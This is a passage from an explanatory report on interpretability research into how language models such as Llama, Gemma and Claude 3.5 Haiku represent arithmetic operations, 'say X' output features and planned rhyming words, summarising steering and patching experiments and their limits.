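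Feucht and colleagues could recover the circle of months at the month's own token throughout the model. The model combines the month and the number in layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring an algorithm from a neat shape, including the helix, unless interventions show that the model uses that shape.

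There is such evidence for the number dials. The team located dials with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 using only ordinary sums, then turned them while Llama answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, setting the sum to 6 in "four months after March" should change the answer from July to June. The answers generally changed as intended, but the team had to make the dials ten times larger than normal. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the study from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

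The study also identifies the 28 neurons in layer 18 whose removal breaks addition in Llama. With those 28 intact and every other neuron in the layer set to zero, accuracy on sums falls only from 95% to 86%. The neurons form groups, one for each period. In the period-5 group, one neuron multiplies two signals, one for hours divisible by five and one for offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five, which makes it very similar to a single entry in a lookup table. But each neuron in the group also writes to the period-5 dial, and their outputs add up to the angle of the right answer.

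In about 17 of the 28 neurons, each factor responds to a different operand when the problem involves months, weekdays or hours. The formula for adding angles needs products of this kind, so gated neurons may let Llama directly perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. On ordinary sums, both factors in all 28 neurons respond to both operands. The team studied only one model and didn't explain how it converts 14 to February.

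### "Add 7" as a position on a dial

In all these examples, the text or the model's knowledge supplies both numbers, so it is arbitrary which of them counts as part of the operation. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin et al., 2025) removes this ambiguity by hiding one of them. Each prompt gives five examples, such as "12 → 19", and then a new number, so the model has to infer the rule "add 7" and apply it. The hidden number k ranges from 1 to 30, and Llama 3 8B Instruct gets 87% of the answers right.

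Adding a fixed number k is one of the cleaner tests of whether a vector encodes an operation. A model can infer likely kinds of answer from the query "France", but it can't infer k from the query 12. A vector also couldn't succeed by boosting a fixed list of answers, because adding 7 to every number from 1 to 100 gives almost the same list as adding 8.

Hu and colleagues gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusted the weights to make the function vector accurate while using few heads. This left 33 heads, and the sum of their average outputs gave 85% accuracy on prompts without examples. Choosing heads by their average indirect effect gave at most 31%, and only 5% with the usual ten heads. This is probably because the task requires a precise number, while most influential heads carry only general information, such as that the answer should be a number. When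 the team left three of the 33 heads unchanged and replaced the outputs of the other 30 with their averages over all values of k, accuracy was still 79%.

The model also relies on these three heads when it has examples. Replacing their outputs with averages cut accuracy from 87% to 43%, while doing the same to three other heads from the 33 almost never made a noticeable difference.

In each of the three heads, six directions account for 97% of the variation between values of k. The team could rotate these into waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The first four track the last digit of k and the other two track its rough size, which is again the division found in Haiku. (Since k stops at 30, a wave with period 50 completes little more than half a cycle, so the directions for size might just as well form a bent line.)

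Here "add 7" and "add 8" are neighbouring positions in the same small subspace rather than two separate features, so an operation can be represented in the same way as an operand. Haiku's "add _9" feature might also be one position in a similar subspace, although nobody has shown this, and in Haiku the 9 comes directly from the prompt.

The three heads read k mainly from the answers in the examples. Each answer contributes its own difference, such as 19 − 12 = 7, even if the examples imply different values of k. When the examples share the same k, the strengths of their contributions tend to be negatively correlated, which Hu and colleagues interpret as later examples correcting errors from earlier ones. Tang and colleagues argue more generally that related tasks differ along only a few directions, but warn that finding those directions doesn't recover the whole circuit.

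### What each account predicts

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Replacing "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" changes a final 5 to an 8 whether the model looks up the digit or turns a dial to it. Both accounts can also explain errors of exactly ten, which make up more than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, as a correct last digit combined with a poor estimate of the sum's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failing to carry causes the errors of −10, and found that these errors are no more common when the last digits add up to more than ten.

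The accounts differ in how they expect one sum to relate to another.

| Question | Separate lookup entries | Rotation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one entry fail alone? | Yes, the model could get 6 + 9 wrong and 6 + 8 right | No, damage to a dial should blur many sums | Removing Llama's two period-2 neurons moves probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity |
| Do some numbers predict the representation of others? | No, each entry could have any direction | Yes, missing numbers should fall into place on the dial | A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also works on the other 20% |
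| Does turning a dial have a consistent effect? | Not necessarily | Yes, the same turn should shift every sum by the same amount | Steering works on several tasks in Llama, but only at ten times normal size |

This evidence favours the rotation, at least for how these open models represent numbers. It is less decisive about how the models combine numbers, because a rotation built from a hundred threshold units could still lose a single entry. None of the evidence comes from Haiku, which may add differently.

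Ameisen and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the only way to divide up the computation. They say their corrected copy of the model rewrites the model's computation in "different basic units", and compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but can differ from it elsewhere. They also say that replacing their features with simpler transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, could still produce useful insights, and they expect better methods in the future.

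One could look for a dial in Haiku by comparing the encoder directions of the ten features from "_0 + _9" to "_9 + _9". If the directions lie in order around a circle, with "_9 + _9" next to "_0 + _9", the dictionary has probably split one dial into ten features. If they are in no particular order, that would be good evidence the entries are separate.

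## What does a "say X" feature do that a feature for X does not?

Haiku's addition circuit ends with features that raise the score of an answer such as 95, much as the say-Paris vector in the opening example raises the score of "Paris". These "say X" features are easy to confuse with features for X.

Amplifying a "say X" feature makes a model produce X, whereas amplifying a feature for X can make it continue as though X were already there. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) amplified each of two Gemma 2 features while the model continued a sentence beginning "She saw". One feature decodes to variants of "hair" and the other to variants of "primary". At high strength, the "hair" feature made the model repeat "hair", but the "primary" feature made it repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary".

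A "say X" feature typically fires just before X rather than on it, has a decoder direction that raises the scores of particular tokens, and lies in a late layer. These signs are only rough guides, and the only way to be sure is to intervene on the feature. For example, the "primary" feature's decoder direction points towards "primary", although the feature doesn't make the model write that word. This is probably because Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to represent incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones, so a direction that records a word can look like one that promotes it.

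### How Haiku reaches "say Austin"

When Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Texas" and "say a capital" features described earlier both activate "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues find a shortcut to the answer alongside this route through Texas.

When the team suppressed either "Dallas" or "capital", "say Austin" weakened, as expected if that feature depends on both the state and the request for a capital. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The team had fixed the labels and groups before running these experiments, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

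The California features in the earlier swap came from a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The Oakland prompt's graph has the same structure as the Dallas prompt's but ends in "say Sacramento". The swap changed the answer without the team injecting "say Sacramento" directly.

Swaps needed a stronger injection when the new features did not represent a US state. Lindsey's team suggests that such features fit less naturally into the circuit. Another possibility is that "say a capital" promotes state capitals more than other capitals, which would also explain why the model named other state capitals, rather than Paris or Tokyo, when the team suppressed "Dallas". But the word "state" in the prompt could have the same effect through other features.

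### Is "say a capital" an operation?

The three questions from the start of the report give different answers for the two "say" features.

| Feature group | What makes it active | What it changes downstream | Does the change depend on the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | "Dallas", or anything else that implies Texas | Helps to activate "say Austin" | It supplies the state |
| Say a capital | Wording that calls for a capital | Favours capitals, and helps to activate the "say" feature for one of them | Yes, if later features combine it with the state |
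| Say Austin | "Texas" and "say a capital" together | Raises the score of "Austin" | No |

"Say Austin" fails the third test, as the say-Paris vector did. It is an act with nothing to act on.

"Say a capital" is harder to classify because its effect on the final scores depends on the state, even when it writes the same vector. Suppose that "Texas" and "say a capital" each add 1 to the input of "say Austin", which fires only when its total input exceeds 1.5. If the state is Texas, turning on "say a capital" raises the total from 1 to 2 and activates "say Austin". If the state is California, the same change activates "say Sacramento".

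On this account "say a capital" passes the third test, but so does "Texas", whose effect depends on whether the prompt asks for a capital or a largest city. The two operands of a sum were symmetric in the same way. The more natural description is that "say a capital" restricts the answer to a class and "Texas" picks out a member of it.

"Say a capital" may also boost every capital directly, like the capital-boosting vector in the opening example. One could separate the two effects by suppressing the feature on the Dallas and Oakland prompts and comparing how the capitals' scores change. If later features combine it with the state, the score for "Austin" should fall more on the Dallas prompt and the score for "Sacramento" more on the Oakland prompt.

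### Building an acronym from its letters

"Say" features can also narrow down an answer without input from a feature for the operand. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG", a single token. The graph's three main paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote tokens with that word's first letter in the right position, and these features lead to "say DAG". An underscore stands for any letter, so "say DA_" covers DAG and DAB, while "say DAG" covers only one token.

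Adding up the effects of the letter features would be enough to find the token for the right acronym. If each feature adds 2 to the score of every token with its letter in the right place, DAG gains 6, DAB gains 4 and LEG gains 2. Each feature has the same effect whatever the rest of the title contains.

The title has its effect at an earlier step. According to Ameisen and colleagues, attention heads carry information from each word to the last token, where MLPs amplify it into a feature for the word's first letter. The "say" features represent the results of taking first letters, and none of them represents taking a first letter in general. Features for being inside an acronym, and for an N at the start of one, also push the model towards the answer. "National" has little influence in the graph, though the team suspects that it affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph can't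 show.

The token that a "say" feature promotes can also depend on the language, as in Haiku's antonym circuit. "Say large" is therefore better understood as promoting the expression of a meaning than as promoting one English word.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

Researchers found units of this kind among ordinary neurons before they found them in transcoders. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that behave alike across five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points. In one copy, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their standard. Almost all of those in the later layers affected the output in one of three simple ways.

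To find the effects, the team multiplied a neuron's output weights w by the matrix U that the model uses to turn its final state into scores:

direct effect on the scores, per unit of activity = U · w

This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. Most neurons have a small effect on many tokens, but the interesting ones have a more distinctive pattern of effects.

| Type of neuron | Effect | Pattern across the vocabulary | Example |
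|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises the scores of related tokens and mostly leaves the rest alone | A few large positive values | Numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years |
| Suppression | Lowers the scores of related tokens and mostly leaves the rest alone | A few large negative values | Tokens that contain an opening bracket |
| Partition | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the other | Large values for most tokens | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't |

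Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the model, until suppression neurons become much more numerous at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They call these neurons "action mechanisms" and compare them to motor neurons. By the third test, though, the neurons are more like "say Austin" than an operation, because their direct effect on the scores is fixed. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that zeroing the shared neurons changes predictions much more than zeroing the others. However, early-layer neurons seem to be particularly important in that result, and prediction neurons are rare in early layers.

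Another neuron in the last layer does something closer to an operation. It writes a large vector in a direction that barely affects any score directly. But the model rescales its final state before calculating the scores, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else. If two candidates have scores of 5 and 3, and the rescaling halves both, the probability of the first falls from 88% to 73%. The change in each score depends on what the score already was, so this neuron passes the third test without being tied to any word. Gurnee and colleagues call it an entropy neuron because it mostly makes the model less certain. They found that increasing its activity sometimes made the model more certain instead, and they don't claim to have shown that the model uses it to express uncertainty.

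### Labels based on activating text

Suppression neurons show clearly why it is risky to label a unit by the text that activates it. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these neurons fire far more often when the next token really is one that they suppress. A neuron that lowers the scores of years therefore tends to fire just before a year, as a neuron that raises them would. Someone who saw only the activating text might label both "about to write a year", although they push the model in opposite directions. (The team's explanation is that suppression neurons correct the prediction when a year is plausible but not certain.)

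*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler case, a feature that activates on text about competition in business but promotes words about war when amplified. Together, the two themes suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based on only the activating text or only the output would miss one of these themes.

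The team compared three ways to label features automatically. The standard method gives a language model the text that most activates a feature and asks it for a description. The second gives the describing model the tokens that the feature's direction decodes to. The third amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and gives the describing model the tokens whose scores change most on average.

They then tested each label on both sides of the feature:

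- For the input, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first set produced higher activity on average.
- For the output, the team generated text while amplifying the feature, and did the same for two random features. The label passed if another language model could match it to the right set of text. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

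Labels based on activating text did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by up to 15–30%. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. The team acknowledges that the output test is fairly noisy. It also depends on a language model's judgement.

In a manual comparison of labels for 100 autoencoder features, the input and output labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for another 23% the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. The distinction between input and output therefore matters for many features, though the comparison included only features whose labels had passed both tests.

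Output-based labels can also help find text that activates a feature. The team took features that had appeared never to fire and built prompts from the tokens that their directions promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of such features in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those in MLP layers. In most successful cases, one of these tokens after the usual start-of-text marker was enough. A feature that fires on the word it promotes is not a typical "say X" feature, so an overlap between the words that activate a feature and the words it promotes doesn't settle which kind it is.

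Output-based labels have a limitation too, because they would probably miss an operation feature whose effect depends on the operand. For example, a feature that made the model give antonyms would promote "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big", and these changes would largely disappear when averaged over 32 random prompts. The method works for "say Austin" because the same word rises each time, and for "say a capital" if the whole class rises.

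### Scoring features by what they do

Arad and colleagues give each autoencoder feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction points to most strongly. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce a token on the list:

output score = P(with the feature amplified) − P(without)

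P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The rank and probability are for the listed token that the model ranks highest. The test needs only one short neutral prompt, "In my experience,". The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

The team scored 6,800 features, 100 chosen at random from each layer of two sizes of Gemma 2. In the first half of each model, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Few features score highly on both.

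Features in between score low on both, and operation features may be most likely to fall in this group. An antonym feature, for example, need not fire on any particular word and has no fixed set of answers to promote. The two scores separate features for X from "say X" features, but neither is designed to detect a feature that acts on an operand.

Even a feature with a high output score may not make the model say the word it seems to stand for. One feature with high input and output scores decodes mainly to "contact", but amplifying it makes the model repeat "lenses", which is further down the list of words it decodes to. Another decodes to "long" and produces "term". These features seem to indicate that the model has just read "contact" or "long", and their output scores are high because the list also includes a word that commonly comes next.

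Selecting features by output score makes steering more effective. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5–0.6 words from the feature's list. For features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1–1.4. Some of this gain is guaranteed, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list.

AxBench is a better test. It rates whether steered text expresses a given concept, stays fluent and follows instructions. The table shows the combined scores for Gemma 2 9B, where higher is better.

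| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues' replication | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selection improves the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own replication. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the benchmark's original figures. The gain is still useful for a test that takes so little compute, though prompting the model works far better.

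Later studies of steering also find that a feature's activity predicts its effect poorly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to produce it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first selects features that fire more often on the relevant task, then discards any that barely change the model's output when amplified. This second step would keep both "primary" and "hair", because it measures how much the output changes, not whether the feature's own word becomes more likely.

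### Words the model could say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a case between representing X and being about to say it, in which the model represents a word that it could say if the occasion arose.

The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for every token in the vocabulary. To do this, it measures how a small change to the state h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final state at that position and all later ones, and averages over 1,000 prompts:

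J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J by the model's readout matrix gives a direction for each token. Adding a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token at some point. The logit lens instead uses the final layer's directions at every layer.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they might have implanted a thought in its activity, then injected the direction for "lightning" while it read the user's message. The model did not name lightning until the point in its reply where it reported the thought. The paper concludes that these directions are not "unconditional impulses" to produce a word.

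They can also serve as operands. The researchers took prompts about France that asked for its capital, language or continent, and replaced the France direction with the China direction in the middle layers. Sonnet 4.5 then gave the answers for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words.

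This makes it harder to separate features for X from "say X" features. The France direction was identified by its tendency to make the model say "France", yet later layers can use it to compute "Paris". So in the middle layers, the same direction can both represent a country and make its name available to say. These directions mainly drive the next token only in the last few layers, where they act like the "say Austin" feature in Haiku.

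But most of what a model represents about a concept doesn't have this dual role. The researchers recorded Sonnet 4.5's state after requests like "Tell me about France" and split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation between concepts. When they used the lens part to change which item the model reported thinking of, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens covers only words that are single tokens, so the remainder may contain some concepts the model could put into words.

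The paper's experiments on language show the difference. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The label "Spanish" alone would therefore not show whether a feature helps the model name the language or write in it.

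## Are planned words represented as actions still to be taken?

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A model could improvise, writing the second line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could plan, choosing the last word before it starts the line and writing towards it. To plan, it has to represent a word that isn't in the text yet. It could do this with a "say X" feature that becomes active early, or with an ordinary feature for X that the rest of the model uses as a target.

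Lindsey and colleagues investigated this by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Instead, they found a route to "rabbit" that runs through the line break:

1. Features on the word "it" activate features for words that rhyme with it.
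2. At the line break, these rhyme features activate features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. As the model writes the second line, the "rabbit" features promote a group that is normally active before comparisons, and the model writes "like".
4. Just before the rhyme, the "rabbit" features activate "say rabbit" features.

To test the route, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. This is partly expected, since "rabbit" and "habit" aren't active anywhere else in the prompt. The injection is more informative, because a "say green" feature should have its largest effect just before the last word, but this feature worked only at the line break, several words earlier.

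Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line. The model replaced "like" with wording that suits "habit", the other candidate, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The team estimated the probabilities of the final words from 500 resampled lines per experiment, so the effect doesn't depend on a single sample.

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new line doesn't rhyme with "light", but its earlier words still lead up to "green".

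The 70% measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers insert. It is less clear how often Haiku forms its own plans, because the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. Jacopin (2026) also points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the original study doesn't report how strongly the team steered the model or how likely the injected words were before steering.

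### The same feature as word and as target

The "green" feature also fires on the word "green" in ordinary text, in a variety of contexts and even when the word is misspelled. In those cases it is a property feature, but at the line break it can determine how the next line ends.

The feature may even represent a meaning more than a word. One of the lines shown for the "rabbit" injection ends with "like a timid hare". This is only one example, but a feature that served to produce the token "rabbit" would be unlikely to cause it.

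So "planning feature" describes what a feature does at a particular position, and the same feature can do something else at another. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "planning" to a combination of a feature, a layer and a token position. A combination counts only if the feature's direction decodes to a word that comes later, and subtracting that direction changes the next token, changes something in between and removes the later word.

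By the three questions used for other candidates, a planned word is more like the France vector than the capital-of vector, because it supplies an item for other parts of the model to use. The "green" feature alone doesn't indicate whether the word is to be written or has just been read, so the instruction to end the line with it must come from the position or from the parts of the model that use the feature there.

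*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) identifies components in Gemma 2 9B that seem to do this reading. Two attention heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at certain points, usually near the end of the line. The team steered the model towards a new rhyme and recorded the two heads' outputs. Inserting only those outputs into an unsteered run recovered 59–93% of the steering's effect on the scores in four couplets. Later MLPs turn the information into particular words. The heads that carry rhymes contribute little when the model answers questions, so other components seem to read planned answers.

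### The by-product objection

The "rabbit" feature is active at the line break, but a skeptic could deny that it represents a plan. A line about grabbing a carrot makes rabbits a likely topic, so the feature could help predict the next few words whatever word ends the next line.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this possibility the breadcrumbs hypothesis, in which the features a model needs for the next token also happen to help with later ones. The alternative is pre-caching, in which a model computes something irrelevant to the next token because it will be useful later. The paper compares the two using myopic training, which stops a model from learning to prepare anything for later positions. The results suggest that GPT-2 does little pre-caching but larger models do more.

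*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis in Gemma 2. It trains a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, then checks which features the map relies on. At every distance, pre-cached features contribute less than features that help with the next token. The test used general web text, though, where planning is less useful than in a poem. How far ahead a model's state is informative also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the state is informative mostly about the next few tokens when the task is to produce strings that follow a formal grammar, but about much later tokens when the task is to find a path.

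Being able to read a later word from a model's state is weak evidence that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. One could predict its future tokens from its internal state, but it has no need to plan. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the tool used to read the state may itself have learned to reconstruct the information.

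Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning, both of which require causal evidence. For forward planning, the early representation of a word must cause the model to produce that word later. For backward planning, the representation must also cause the model to write a context that the word fits. Haiku meets both conditions in the carrot couplet.

The two conditions don't fully rule out the skeptic's view, because a topic could meet them too. Suppressing the topic of rabbits would also remove both a comparison to a rabbit and the word itself. But changing the topic to green should let "green" appear anywhere in the line, whereas in most trials Haiku put the injected word at the end. Rhyme features activate "rabbit" and "habit", which also suggests that the model selects the words partly by sound.

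### Planning one word ahead

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler case. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose the article before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

In the successful model, features for "accountant" are active before the article and lead to "say an" features. As in Haiku, these early features seem to represent the word itself, even in text where the model isn't planning. On a similar Spanish task, the features for the planned noun can't just be instructions to write the Spanish word, because they also fire on the English word for it, which has no grammatical gender.

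Setting the planning features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" when it was correct. Multiplying them by five on examples the models got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because a model chooses "a" by default.

An "accountant" feature might also favor "an" directly, rather than through "say an" features. To check, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all others fixed. The effects became much weaker, so much of the planning features' influence passes through the "say an" features. The model may still treat "an accountant" as one familiar phrase rather than making two decisions. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same pattern appears in "there is 1 dog left", which is harder to explain as a single unit.

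Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 60 short programming problems that it solves. They found both planning and improvisation, sometimes within one program. In one case, the model has to sort a list by the second item in each entry, so it needs to write a "1" later in the line. Subtracting features for "1" early on makes the model close the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the "1" never appears.

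This is weaker evidence than it seems. Once the model closes the bracket, there is no place left for the "1", so suppressing a feature that merely encouraged the comma would also remove the "1". The only evidence linking the feature to the later "1" is that its direction decodes to that token.

### Which models use the line break?

Nainani's team also gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot couplet. The model completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but no group of features met their criteria for planning. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, when cues about sound and compulsion (the latter from "had to grab") combined to select the word.

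Other studies have tested many more models by steering or patching. Maar's team steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's states over 85 lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

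They conclude that planning is universal, but the first result doesn't show this. Adding a vector to "brick" to make it resemble "pain" may only change which sound the model retrieves from that word when it reaches the end of the next line. A model that chose its rhyme only at that point, without planning, would respond the same way.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested separately whether the line break contains information about the rhyme and whether the model uses it. They trained linear classifiers to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later on average. Classifiers at the line break did much better than classifiers predicting equally far ahead in general text, which did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The advantage of the line break over the next token grew with model size and was clear in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models.

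They then replaced the state at one token with the state from a poem with a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line used the new rhyme when they replaced the state at every layer.

| Model | State replaced at last word of first line | State replaced at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
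| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. The Qwen and Llama models in the table also have information about the rhyme there, but they don't use it and rely on the last word before the break instead. The unused information is the by-product that the skeptic describes.

In Gemma 3 27B, the information appears to move from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced the state at one layer at a time, the effect at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, while the effect at the line break rose to 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads account for about 90% of that effect. The experiments use only five pairs of poems, so the figures are uncertain (the 95% interval around 63% is 48% to 78%). Size alone can't explain the difference between models, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't show this shift.

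### Do the words in between lead to the rhyme?

A model that doesn't use the line break could still plan from the last word of the first line. The best test is whether the middle of the second line makes the coming rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. This shows, for example, whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" still produces a word that rhymes with "brick".

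In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs. This is good evidence that the rhyme influences earlier words, though part of the effect may be thematic. Many words ending in "-ight", such as "night" and "light", have related meanings, so a vector averaged over lines that end in them could encode a topic as well as a sound.

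Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion from 985 first lines of couplets. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another rhyme. The larger Qwen3 models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. But the words a model wrote under steering didn't make it any easier to end on the new rhyme. When the team steered a model towards that rhyme and let it choose only the last word, it did equally well after those words and after the original ones.

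The two tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, so the model already had a strong cue for the rhyme, and any help from the words in between could be hard to see. Maar's team removed every cue except those words. Both studies include Qwen3 models, so the rhyme most likely influences the rest of the line, but only weakly.

Hanna and Ameisen's circuits support the same conclusion. The Qwen3 models they studied do little planning when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an upcoming line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it needs to rhyme.

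### When the early feature is "say X"

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The transcoders available for these models didn't come with attribution graphs, so Jacopin chose features whose decoder directions point to rhyming words. This method mostly selects "say X" features. Injecting them at the line break had a very different effect from injecting "green" in Haiku.

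In one Gemma 2 2B experiment, injecting the word "around" almost always made the model say it immediately instead of saving it for the end of the line. It was the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme typically didn't change, as in "Around the town, she went about." Steering slightly raised the number of lines with the new rhyme, from 21 to 38. But when Jacopin excluded lines that contained the injected word, there were 17 lines with the new rhyme without steering and none with it.

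These features may have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced the whole state at the line break in Gemma 2 2B with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines used the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" in these models, and doesn't treat the result as refuting the Haiku study.

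A "say X" feature can act as a plan over a short distance. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features such as "say night" that were active a few words early, before the model wrote "in the night". They injected such features into 100 passages from children's stories. The models often produced the feature's word, and the larger models sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to it, such as "had a recurring dream". The results were sensitive to injection strength, and few outputs contained the word, made sense and also adapted the preceding words to fit it.

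## Are operations carried by features at all, or by the weights that connect them?

Every candidate so far, from function vectors to planned words, is a pattern of activity that lasts for one run of the model. The weights stay the same between runs, and a pattern has an effect only through the later weights that act on it. Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference to a function. Taking that comparison literally, one could therefore object that an antonym vector only selects the antonym operation rather than encoding it.

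Call the pattern of activity the selector and the weights that respond to it the routine. In the simplest case,

answer = s₁A₁x + s₂A₂x

where x is the operand, A₁ and A₂ are matrices stored in the weights, and s₁ and s₂ are the selector. Setting s₁ to 1 and s₂ to 0 applies the first operation, but those two numbers reveal nothing about A₁. A real function vector is bigger, though still small compared with a routine. In GPT-J it has 4,096 entries, while a general linear map from one state to another has about 16.8 million.

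The objection fits some of the earlier results well. Vectors built from different heads, or from prompts in different formats, can be nearly at right angles and still trigger the same operation. That would be odd if each vector contained the operation, but not if each one only triggers an operation that the weights carry out.

The comparison to a function call fits other results badly. The vector for labelling film reviews seems to supply nearly the whole change itself, leaving little for a called routine to do. The "add 7" vector is a position on a dial, so it is more like the 7 in add(x, 7) than the name "add".

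Where the objection holds, methods that look for directions in a model's activations will find what selects an operation but miss the computation that carries it out. Several newer methods try to describe that computation.

| Method | What one unit is | What the unit contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction in the model's activity | A fixed direction, at varying strength |
| Transcoder | A direction to read and a direction to write | A fixed direction, at varying strength |
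| Jacobian autoencoder | A connection between an input feature and an output feature | The change in one feature per unit of change in the other |
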